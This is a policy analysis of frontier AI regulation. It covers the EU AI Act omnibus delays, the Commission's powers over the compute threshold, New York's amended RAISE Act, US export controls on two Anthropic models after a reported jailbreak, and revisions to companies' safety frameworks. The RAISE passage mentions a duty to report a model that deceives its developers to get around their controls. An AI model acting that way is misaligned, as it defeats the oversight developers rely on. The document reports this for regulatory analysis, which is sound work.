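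For machinery, the effect depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write. The final law removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in machines and requires the Commission to add corresponding ones to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must do this by delegated act, a shorter procedure that needs no vote in favour. If the new requirements are equivalent, manufacturers will have one set of rules to follow and workers will keep the same protection. If they are late or weaker, the change will have reduced protection, even though the law is meant to keep it consistent.

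Parliament and the Council also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software used only for convenience or efficiency, for example, no longer counts. The new text still covers any system whose failure would endanger health or safety, which should prevent the most obvious abuse. But manufacturers will usually be the first to judge whether a failure could be dangerous, so the amendment gives them another decision to make about how their own products are classified.

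The same law fills a gap in protection through what it calls a technical correction. The amendment adds provisions of EU aviation law to those under which the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The label "technical" may therefore not show whether a change makes the rules stricter or weaker.

### What the postponement costs

The first argument for the new dates is that technical standards were late. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and good risk management, and expects European standards bodies to work out the details. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Much of the official guidance was also late, and some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Under the original dates, companies would have had to spend money on meeting requirements without knowing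 how regulators would interpret them.

This is a better reason than most of those American agencies gave for extending their deadlines, because companies had not caused the delay. But the standards were only one way to comply, and a provider could have used its own methods and documented them. The Commission and the national governments were also responsible for some of the missing guidance and authorities, so they helped create the urgency that they then used to justify a postponement. The people whom the high-risk rules protect will bear the consequences of that postponement.

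How much those people lose is uncertain. A duty without standards or inspectors might have done little in its first year, so postponing it by 16 months probably deprives them of less than 16 months of full protection. But some systems will avoid the duties for longer than 16 months. The AI Act generally exempts a high-risk system that was already on the market when the duties began, until its provider significantly changes the design. The amended law makes clear that the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements.

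Software changes often, so many providers may lose the exemption quickly. But the exemption gives them a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid describing later updates as significant. An impact assessment could have estimated how many systems would reach the market during the extra months and how long they were likely to stay in use.

### What Parliament and the Council changed

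The legislators undid several of the Commission's deepest cuts. They kept the literacy and registration duties in reduced form. They also restored the stricter rule that companies may use sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to detect bias only when this is "strictly necessary".

They also replaced the Commission's movable start for the high-risk duties with fixed dates. This makes planning easier and removes the Commission's influence over the timing. It also rules out the earlier start that the proposal would have allowed if the standards had been ready in time.

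The new bans were the largest addition. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), companies have been banned since 2 December 2026 from selling or using AI systems to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling also covers general image generators if users can easily and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament and the Council thus used a simplification law to respond quickly to a new harm.

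They could also use it to loosen rules in ways that the Commission had not proposed. The change for machinery and the narrower definition of a safety component entered the text during the negotiations, and neither institution had to assess their effects first. In its April policy, the European Commission complained that the Council has never assessed its own substantial amendments and that Parliament, which used to assess some, no longer does. The Commission has an interest in saying this, since it would like fewer changes to its proposals, but it is right that a law can pass by a large majority before anyone has estimated the effects of its most important amendments.

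### What changed for general-purpose models

The omnibus did not reduce the central obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models. They must still document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models keep their extra duties on systemic risk, which include reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against theft. None of the 47 recitals explaining the law describes a change to these duties. The law did not postpone the Commission's power to enforce them either.

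The amendment did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for these models through a formal legal act, which could have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU. The recitals describe formal approval as unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. Developers keep all their duties, and they can still use a code that the authorities have judged adequate to help show that they comply. But the Commission has lost one way to give the code more force, particularly towards companies that refuse to sign it.

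Supervision became more centralised. If a company develops both a model and a product based on it, such as a chatbot, the Commission's AI Office will generally be the only authority that supervises the product under the AI Act. This now also applies when different subsidiaries of the same group develop the model and the product, so a company cannot avoid the office by dividing the work between subsidiaries. For these products, the office gains powers to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

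National authorities can ask the AI Office to act, and it has four months to tell them whether it will. Leaving the decision to the office should prevent 27 countries from reaching different conclusions about the same chatbot, but national authorities generally cannot take over if the office lacks staff or is reluctant to act. The law calls for the Commission to give the office enough money and experts but sets no minimum.

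Some frontier developers also benefit indirectly from the postponement. A company that supplies a model for use in someone else's high-risk system will have to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The omnibus added the words "AI model" to this rule, making it clearer that model developers are covered. But the omnibus also postponed the rule along with other high-risk provisions, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a frontier model cannot rely on it until December 2027.

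The AI omnibus is weak evidence that simplification has already eroded frontier AI obligations in Europe, but better evidence of how it could. The Commission proposed abolishing a public register and a duty to train staff as simplification, without an impact assessment, and it could have included a cut to frontier model duties in the same proposal.

### A neutral name or a practical repair

Critics think the name hides what the omnibus laws are for. In *Omnibus to Nowhere*, Vauchez (2026) argues that the Commission used a tool for routine housekeeping to rewrite EU law, including on AI, in favour of business. On this view, a vote in Parliament is a weak safeguard, because a majority already supports deregulation and a bland name keeps the public from noticing. Kergueno and colleagues found that the Commission had prepared Omnibus I through limited closed-door consultations in which large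 companies and those with links to the United States were over-represented.

Defenders can point out that Parliament and the Council debated the AI proposal for seven months, rejected some of its weakest parts and added two bans. Nobody had to go to court to obtain a vote, and the public could read the proposal long before it became law. An American interim final rule offers none of this. Defenders can also argue that rules nobody knows how to follow reduce respect for the law, and that correcting them early is better than enforcing them badly.

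Industry considers the simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. At SEAP's November 2026 debate, participants said that companies which had prepared early for the sustainability rules felt penalised when the EU postponed or changed them. The speakers, who included a member of the responsible commissioner's staff and a representative of the employers' group BusinessEurope, agreed that urgent procedures should be the exception. Even SEAP's members, who make their living by influencing such laws, complained of a "permanent emergency mode". One omnibus had involved three lead committees and about two dozen negotiators in Parliament, with constant pressure to widen its scope.

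The defenders have the better case on the high-risk dates, since the standards were missing and Parliament and the Council voted openly to wait for them. The critics are right that the "simplification" label covered cuts in protection as well as in paperwork. Both institutions noticed the problem with the register, but they might not notice a less visible change, such as a new definition in a technical annex.

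The duties could also be postponed again. Under the amended law, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time for the new dates, but the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 whether or not it does. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay. The Commission could avoid a second rush by publishing its progress well before the deadline and assessing alternatives while there is still time to consult on them.

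## Powers to change the AI Act's frontier obligations without a new law

The AI omnibus needed votes in Parliament and the Council and took about eight months. The European Commission has quicker ways to change what the AI Act requires of frontier developers. It can change which models the heaviest duties cover, what developers must document and what evidence of compliance it accepts. It can't delete developers' duties or lower the maximum fines, because no clause lets it amend those parts of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the amended text of the Act, which sets out the Commission's powers.

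### What "non-essential" means

The strongest of these tools is the delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it only for "non-essential elements" of a law. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves, and they must define in the law what the delegated power is for, what it covers and how long it lasts.

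The "non-essential" label therefore sets the procedure, as "technical" does in the United States. A US agency calls a change technical when it makes the change, whereas Parliament and the Council call part of a law non-essential when they delegate the power to change it, perhaps years before anyone knows how the Commission will use that power. In the European Union's AI omnibus law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they applied the label to a new power to limit some requirements for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

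Courts can overrule the classification of a rule as non-essential. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice struck down rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders, which let border guards stop, board and search ships. The Council had adopted the rules as a supplement to an existing law. The Court held that they involved political choices and interfered with fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to decide them. It also held that whether something is essential depends on objective factors a court can review, not on the legislature's opinion alone.

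Even a test method can conflict with an essential element. The vacuum-cleaner maker Dyson challenged the Commission's energy-label rules, which relied on tests with an empty dust container, although the underlying law required the label to reflect energy consumption during use. In 2017 the Court of Justice treated that requirement as essential, and in 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the rules.

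A court can dismiss such a case because of who brought it, even if the argument is sound. In 2016 the Commission let diesel cars in new road tests exceed the nitrogen-oxide limit that Parliament and the Council had set. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to change the limit. In 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed the case because the rules did not directly concern the cities in the legal sense. An AI safety group would probably meet the same obstacle, but member governments, Parliament and the Council would not.

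A court would probably accept a moderate increase in the AI Act's compute threshold, because Parliament and the Council expressly let the Commission change that number, which they had not done with the diesel limit. An increase large enough to exempt every existing model would in effect abolish the duties, and the Commission would struggle to defend that as a non-essential change.

### The compute threshold

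The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to show that its model is an exception.

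Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, when needed to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must first consult experts from every member government, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback. It does not have to consult the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it on these models, though a recital encourages it to engage with scientists, industry and civil society.

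After the Commission adopts the change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament can block the change only with a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against blocking it. The Council needs a qualified majority, meaning a large majority of governments that together represent most of the EU's population. If the Commission adopted an increase on 1 February 2027 and nobody objected, it could take effect in early May, or in early August after an extension.

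One serious comment can stop a US direct final rule, but members of the public who oppose a delegated act have to persuade hundreds of politicians or most of the EU's governments.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but changes already in force would stand. The power runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically for five years unless either institution opposes the renewal by about the start of May that year.

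### What a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would lose

Suppose the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 to match California's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would go from three times the threshold to less than a third of it. If nobody showed by other means that the model had high-impact capabilities, its developer's duties would change as follows.

| Duty | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26, closed model | Threshold of 10^26, open-source model |
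|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | Yes | No | No |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Yes | No | No |
| Track and report serious incidents | Yes | No | No |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack | Yes | No | No |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Yes, in less detail | No |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes | No |
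| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The open-source model would lose more because the Act exempts such models from several ordinary duties unless they pose systemic risk. Anyone can download and modify these models, so their developer cannot recall them if a danger appears later.

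The Commission would also lose its power to evaluate the model for systemic risks, because that power covers only models in the systemic-risk class. It could still demand documents and check whether the developer met its remaining duties.

The higher threshold would remove only the presumption that the model belongs to the class. If the model matched the most advanced ones, it would still belong, and its developer would still have to notify the Commission. But the developer would be the first to judge whether it matched them, and the Act sets no benchmark score for deciding this. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could easily persuade itself that some rival's model was more advanced.

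### Bringing the model back by designation

The Commission could restore all the lost duties by designating the model. It can act on its own initiative or after a reasoned alert from the scientific panel, and neither Parliament nor the Council has a vote. It would consider the criteria in Annex XIII, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

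Designation makes raising the threshold less dangerous, but the Commission has to find a model below the threshold, gather evidence and defend its decision, whereas a developer above the threshold has to argue for its own exemption. Some of the best evidence would come from evaluations and incident reports, which the developer would no longer have to produce.

Designating models individually also takes staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher threshold released 30 models and that assessing each one took two officials a month. The unit would need ten people for six months, more than a quarter of its staff, to decide which models to bring back under the obligations. It could designate a few obvious cases, but using designation in place of a general rule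 would take up much of its staff's time.

The Commission can also change the designation criteria by delegated act, with the same objection period. For example, raising the business-user figure from 10,000 to 100,000 would make it harder to show that a specialised model had a high impact on the market. An increase in the compute threshold would then weaken the rules more, even if each change looked modest alone.

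### Documentation, and how to count computing power

The Commission can use delegated acts to amend two annexes that list what developers must document, but only in response to technological development. One annex covers information for the authorities, and the other covers information for companies that build on a model. For models with systemic risk, the first annex requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, of adversarial testing. If the Commission deleted those entries, developers would still have to test their models, but the AI Office would have less material for checking the tests.

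Another delegated power covers methods for measuring the computing power and energy that developers report. It is meant to make documentation comparable, but the choice of what to count can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for initial training, 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If fine-tuning were not counted, the total would be 9 × 10^24, which is below it.

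The Act's recitals count all three activities, so a court could well reject a method that left one out. Less obvious choices, such as how to treat abandoned training runs, are more open to argument. A measuring rule looks far more technical than a new threshold, and fewer people are likely to read it.

### The code of practice, guidelines and standards

The Act's duties are broad, so developers look to other documents to find out what they must do. Neither Parliament nor the Council has a three-month period to object to any of these documents.

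| Tool | Who changes it | Whom they consult | Who can block the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Drafters whom the AI Office brings together | Developers, and others who take part | Nobody formally, though the Commission can find the code inadequate |
| Common rules, if the code is inadequate | The Commission | A committee of national governments | The committee, by qualified majority |
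| Guidelines | The Commission | The AI Board, made up of member governments' representatives | Nobody |
| Official European standards | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | National standards organisations and interested groups | The standards bodies' members, or the Commission by withholding legal recognition |

A weaker code would change what a developer could use to show compliance without changing the law's wording. The current code commits developers to assigning four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If a revised code dropped assurance, a developer could follow it in full without assigning anyone to check whether the people responsible for the other three had done their work.

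The Commission must publish an assessment of whether the code covers the Act's duties and take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, but the board has no veto. Formal approval of the code required an implementing act, on which a committee of national governments votes. When the omnibus ended formal approval, it also removed the only vote governments would have had on the code. The article on developers' duties still mentions an "approved" code, although no procedure for approving one remains.

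Interpretation can matter even when the code's wording stays the same. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) analyses the commitment on risk responsibilities, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the analysis to produce priorities and a detailed checklist. This makes a vague commitment easier to follow and enforce. But developers may also treat the priorities, which nobody votes on, as a guide to what they can leave until later.

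The Commission issued guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported mainly as practical help for companies, also affect who counts as a developer. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which is more than 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. A company could substantially change such a model's behaviour with far less compute.

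The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission is the only authority that enforces the rules on these models. If it interprets a duty leniently, no national regulator can enforce a stricter interpretation. The Commission can revise the guidelines whenever it considers this necessary.

Standards could eventually matter more than either document. Developers may rely on the code only until an official European standard is published. Following that standard will then give them the usual presumption of compliance, which following the code does not. The engineers who write the standard may well design better tests than legislators could, but they will also decide how much testing is enough, which is partly a judgment about how much risk the public should bear.

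### Where the Act forbids lower protection

A non-regression clause forbids changes that reduce the existing level of protection. The AI Act attaches one to several of the Commission's powers over high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Under Article 6, the Commission can change the conditions that exempt some of these systems only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" and does not decrease the overall level of protection. Article 7 sets a similar limit on removing uses from the high-risk list. Parliament and the Council also added a non-regression clause to the new power over AI in regulated products.

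Article 51 has no such clause for the compute threshold, and neither do the powers over the designation criteria and the documentation annexes. Someone challenging an increase in the threshold therefore could not win merely by showing that it reduced protection. Judges might also infer that Parliament and the Council left the clause out on purpose, since they included it elsewhere in the Act.

A challenger could still argue that an increase meant simply to cut companies' costs is unlawful, because the Commission may change the threshold only when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The challenger could also cite the Act's stated purpose, which includes a high level of protection of health and safety. But "state of the art" refers to the technology rather than its danger, and courts usually give the Commission wide discretion over technical judgments.

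The omission may have been sensible, because if the Commission could never release a model from its duties, it could never raise a threshold that had become too low. The lack of an equivalent to Article 6's evidence requirement is harder to explain, since that requirement would still let the Commission raise the threshold. The Act requires a yearly review of the high-risk list and the banned practices, but not of the threshold.

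### What the Commission has done so far

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for the AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The first item on the list was an implementing act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines. The note listed the systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice as low priorities, though it was unclear whether these would be postponed until after 2026.

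That order is risky because the Commission could raise the threshold, releasing models from the frontier obligations, before it updated the criteria for bringing them back. The Commission could still use the existing criteria in the meantime, and whether it wanted a higher threshold at all was unclear from the note.

Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 when the amended Act appeared in July.

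The Commission has since been gathering relevant evidence. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The chair and vice-chair of the scientific panel also attended. The Commission could therefore get outside advice on a new threshold quickly, though the Act doesn't require it to seek any.

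### Should the threshold rise?

There are serious arguments for raising the threshold. It dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Act reserves its heaviest duties for models that match the most advanced ones, and many of these models may be well behind. Their developers would have to pay for evaluations designed for more dangerous systems. A 36-person unit might also protect the public better by examining ten models thoroughly than fifty superficially.

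But better algorithms are also a reason to lower the threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 operations using about 4 × 10^23, a 27th as many. If a certain level of skill in biology or hacking was dangerous in 2023, a threshold meant to catch models with that skill would have to fall, although one meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise as companies trained larger ones.

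The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as those models improve. This makes sense for unfamiliar dangers, which are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, but less sense for known ones, because a model does not become safer when more capable models are released. The public may have better defences by then, but the Commission would need evidence of that.

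Replacing the compute threshold with capability tests would address the problem more directly, but developers can estimate compute before training begins, whereas test results come later and depend on how hard the tester tries. The Commission, which already has the power to add benchmarks, could keep a compute figure as an early warning and use tests to decide which models need the full duties.

If the Commission does raise the threshold, it could publish a list of the models that would leave the systemic-risk class and designate the dangerous ones as systemic-risk models before the change takes effect. The three-month objection period would give it time to do so. Without such a list, Parliament and the Council would not know which models would leave the class when deciding whether to object.

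## American frontier AI rules: state laws, export controls and company safety frameworks

No American agency has the European Commission's power to change a frontier AI threshold on its own. California and New York wrote their thresholds into statutes, so changing one takes a bill and a vote. The federal government has restricted access to particular models through export law, which is largely exempt from notice and comment. Many of a developer's practical duties come from its own safety framework, which the company can rewrite. In all three settings, it matters how a change is classified, and outsiders often have less chance to contest the classification than in ordinary federal rulemaking.

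### New York's RAISE Act before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and an amending bill replaced its text in March 2026. The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with its replacement, *S. 8828*.

| Provision | Passed in 2025 | Amended in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Drops big spenders with little revenue, adds rich companies that trained cheaply |
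| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | Looser |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Stricter |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of such harm | No ban | Looser |
| Test results | Keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Publish summaries with each new model | Less detail, more publicity |
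| Risks from internal use | No regular reports | Summaries to the state, by default every three months | Stricter |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Slightly stricter |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Looser |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Looser |
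| Court order against a violation | The attorney general can seek one | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Oversight | Existing state bodies | A new office that can make rules | Stricter |

The amended text kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but narrowed what developers must report. Hochul had first proposed California's 15-day deadline, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) counted the return to 72 hours as a significant reversal in the legislators' favour. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. Under the 2025 text, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft if it was evidence of greater risk. Under the amended text, it would normally have nothing to report until somebody was killed or injured, which may be too late to stop the thief from using the model.

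The amended Act adds one early warning by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The reporting duty now covers frontier developers of every size, but the clause that sets the fines mentions only large ones. A smaller developer that hides an incident would break the law without facing a fine under that clause.

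The release ban was probably the most important loss. The amended Act requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. A company must therefore keep any promise in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, but the Act doesn't require it to make such a promise.

### How New York described the changes

In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". ("Clarifications" was the law firm's word for what she and the legislature had agreed.) Her objection had some merit, because the 2025 text did not specify how much risk was "unreasonable", and a developer could have tested a model for months without knowing whether it was allowed to release it. Lawmakers could have fixed this by defining the tests, but they made the law clearer only by deleting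 the ban.

The official summary in the New York State Assembly's *A09449*, the same bill in the other chamber, reads like a description of a new law. It lists transparency requirements and an oversight office but mentions neither the ban nor the fines. A reader would have to notice the abbreviation "Rpld & add" above the summary to learn that the bill repealed anything.

City & State called the amended Act watered down, and Andrews wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that it reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. The Act's sponsors treated it as a victory. Senator Andrew Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Assembly Member Alex Bores said it proved that California's law was "not the ceiling". These accounts are compatible because the amended Act is stricter than California's law in several places but weaker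 than the bill New York's legislature had passed six months earlier.

The procedure also has a modest name in New York, "chapter amendment." The governor agrees to sign a bill in return for changes, and legislative leaders then introduce a second bill to make them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul does this often. In 2025 she negotiated amendments to 88 of the 856 bills that passed and vetoed another 140, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

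Most of the bargaining over RAISE took place in private and close to the deadline. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul opened by proposing to replace the bill's whole text with California's, with only days left to sign or veto it. One of Lapowsky's two sources, both of whom had seen the draft, summed up the message as "Take it or leave it." A political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had just launched an advertisement attacking Bores and the Act, and one source guessed that it had scared the governor. Her spokesperson replied that donations had no effect on her decisions. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her. According to the sources, her draft went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked.

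The amendment then went through the ordinary legislative steps. Its sponsors introduced it on 6 January 2026, the Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March. Anyone could read the bill during those nine weeks, but its terms were already settled. Hochul had written in her memorandum that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators could legally have refused to pass the second bill, and the stricter original would then have taken effect that March. But they would have been breaking a deal with a governor whose vetoes they never override, according to New York Focus.

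The best argument for the amendment is consistency. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because companies working across state lines would know what to expect. Large developers already have to follow California's law, so a second law with different definitions would add compliance costs even where it made nobody safer. This argument supports using the same definitions and forms, but it does much less to explain the cut in the fines, since a company can easily understand a fine at either level.

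### Changes that need no bill

The amended Act also lets duties change without new legislation. For example, a large developer can ask the new office to accept a different schedule for its summaries of risks from internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider whether they would benefit from asking for a less frequent schedule. If the office agreed to annual summaries, the effect on that company would be the same as if the statute had been amended, and the Act doesn't require the office to announce the agreement.

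A second provision lets the office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least "substantially equivalent" to New York's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, as long as it sends the office copies of its reports. This avoids duplicate paperwork. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying, but until it does, weakening a designated federal guidance document would also weaken the reporting duty in New York, even if the state had not changed its own rules.

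The office can also tighten the rules. In September 2026, when it made its first full-time hire, Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Act allows regulations that "implement" its provisions and lets the office consider extra reporting and publication requirements. A mandatory shutdown mechanism is neither a report nor a publication, so a developer could argue that requiring one would create a new duty, not implement the Act. The office could more easily defend a rule requiring developers to report stolen weights, which would restore part of what the amendment removed.

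California's lawmakers kept more control over the definitions, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations take effect only if lawmakers pass a bill. The updates are meant to ensure that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier of development and "large" developer still refers to well-resourced companies. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would cover them.

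California had considered a faster method. Committee amendments to SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027 without new legislation, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The European Commission has a similar power over its compute threshold. The method California chose makes it harder for officials to exempt developers by calling a threshold increase technical, but it also makes urgent corrections wait for the legislature, even if everyone agrees that the threshold is missing dangerous models.

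### Why export controls escape public comment

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act. The Commerce Department can restrict an export without publishing a proposal or finding good cause to skip that step. It often invites comments but doesn't have to. Most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court do not apply.

There are sensible reasons for this. Foreign buyers who read about a coming restriction could stock up before it began, and officials may be relying on intelligence they cannot publish. But classifying a measure as an export control settles nearly all the procedural questions at once, whereas an agency that calls a rule urgent must at least explain why, and a court may later review that explanation.

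In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration used this freedom to issue the AI diffusion rule as an interim final rule. It limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world and, as Lawfare describes, added model weights to the list of controlled items. It covered only the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule took effect immediately, although companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and the public could comment until the same day.

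On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department's reason, quoted by Just Security, was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Many companies agreed, and the new administration was entitled to a different policy. But the announcement ended the duties two days before most of them applied and before the comment period had closed. The department had also imposed the controls without waiting for comments.

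### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A year later the same administration used export controls to restrict AI models more severely than any American law had. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Then on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive banning non-US nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

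Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. According to Lawfare, the ban was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

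According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The company replied that models already on the market posed the same risk, and that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts both positions.

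The Commerce Department eased its export controls on Mythos 5 in late June, when Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* found that the letter did little to explain the use of export controls in the first place. The department lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them.

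Acting quickly may have been right. If the jailbreak gave attackers serious help, a comment period would have left the model exposed for months, and a published proposal might have told more people how to exploit it. But the export label also determined the remedy. The directive barred allied defenders, who might have been using the model to repair software, but not American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works equally well. An ordinary safety order could have required Anthropic to fix the fault or block certain requests from all users.

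The legal basis was doubtful as well. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export rules a strained fit, partly because a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that "potential access" to information is not a release of it. The department could in principle have created a separate control category for the models. But the category for model weights was to come from the diffusion rule, which the administration had abandoned through an announcement in 2025. It therefore lacked the clearest legal basis for tightening the rules in 2026.

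Critics came from both sides of politics. The free-market R Street Institute argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that the directive amounted to the mandatory approval system that the president's order had just ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary one. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the outcome de facto licensing that was "voluntary" in name only. Just Security reports that some people suspected a connection with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. The government may have had a good reason for singling out one developer, but it published no findings and took no comments, so outsiders had little way to tell.

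The episode shows that the government can act within a day when it thinks a model is dangerous, which people who want stricter AI rules might welcome. But the government can also withdraw by letter any restriction it imposes that way, so developers and the public would find such protection hard to rely on.

### When a company revises its own framework

California's and New York's laws leave the content of a safety framework mostly to the developer, whereas the EU's code of practice gives developers a common set of commitments. The state laws do control how a large developer changes its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", California's statute requires it to publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's amended Act uses the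 same wording. The Act's 2025 version required developers to publish material changes but not to justify them, so the amendment improved this part of the law.

Neither statute defines "material", and the developer is the first to decide whether a change qualifies. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release, and the company changes "two weeks" to "an appropriate period". The company could call this a clarification that gives experts more time when they need it, but it would also allow release after two days of testing. Comparing the company's obligations before and after shows that the change is material, whatever the company's reason for making it.

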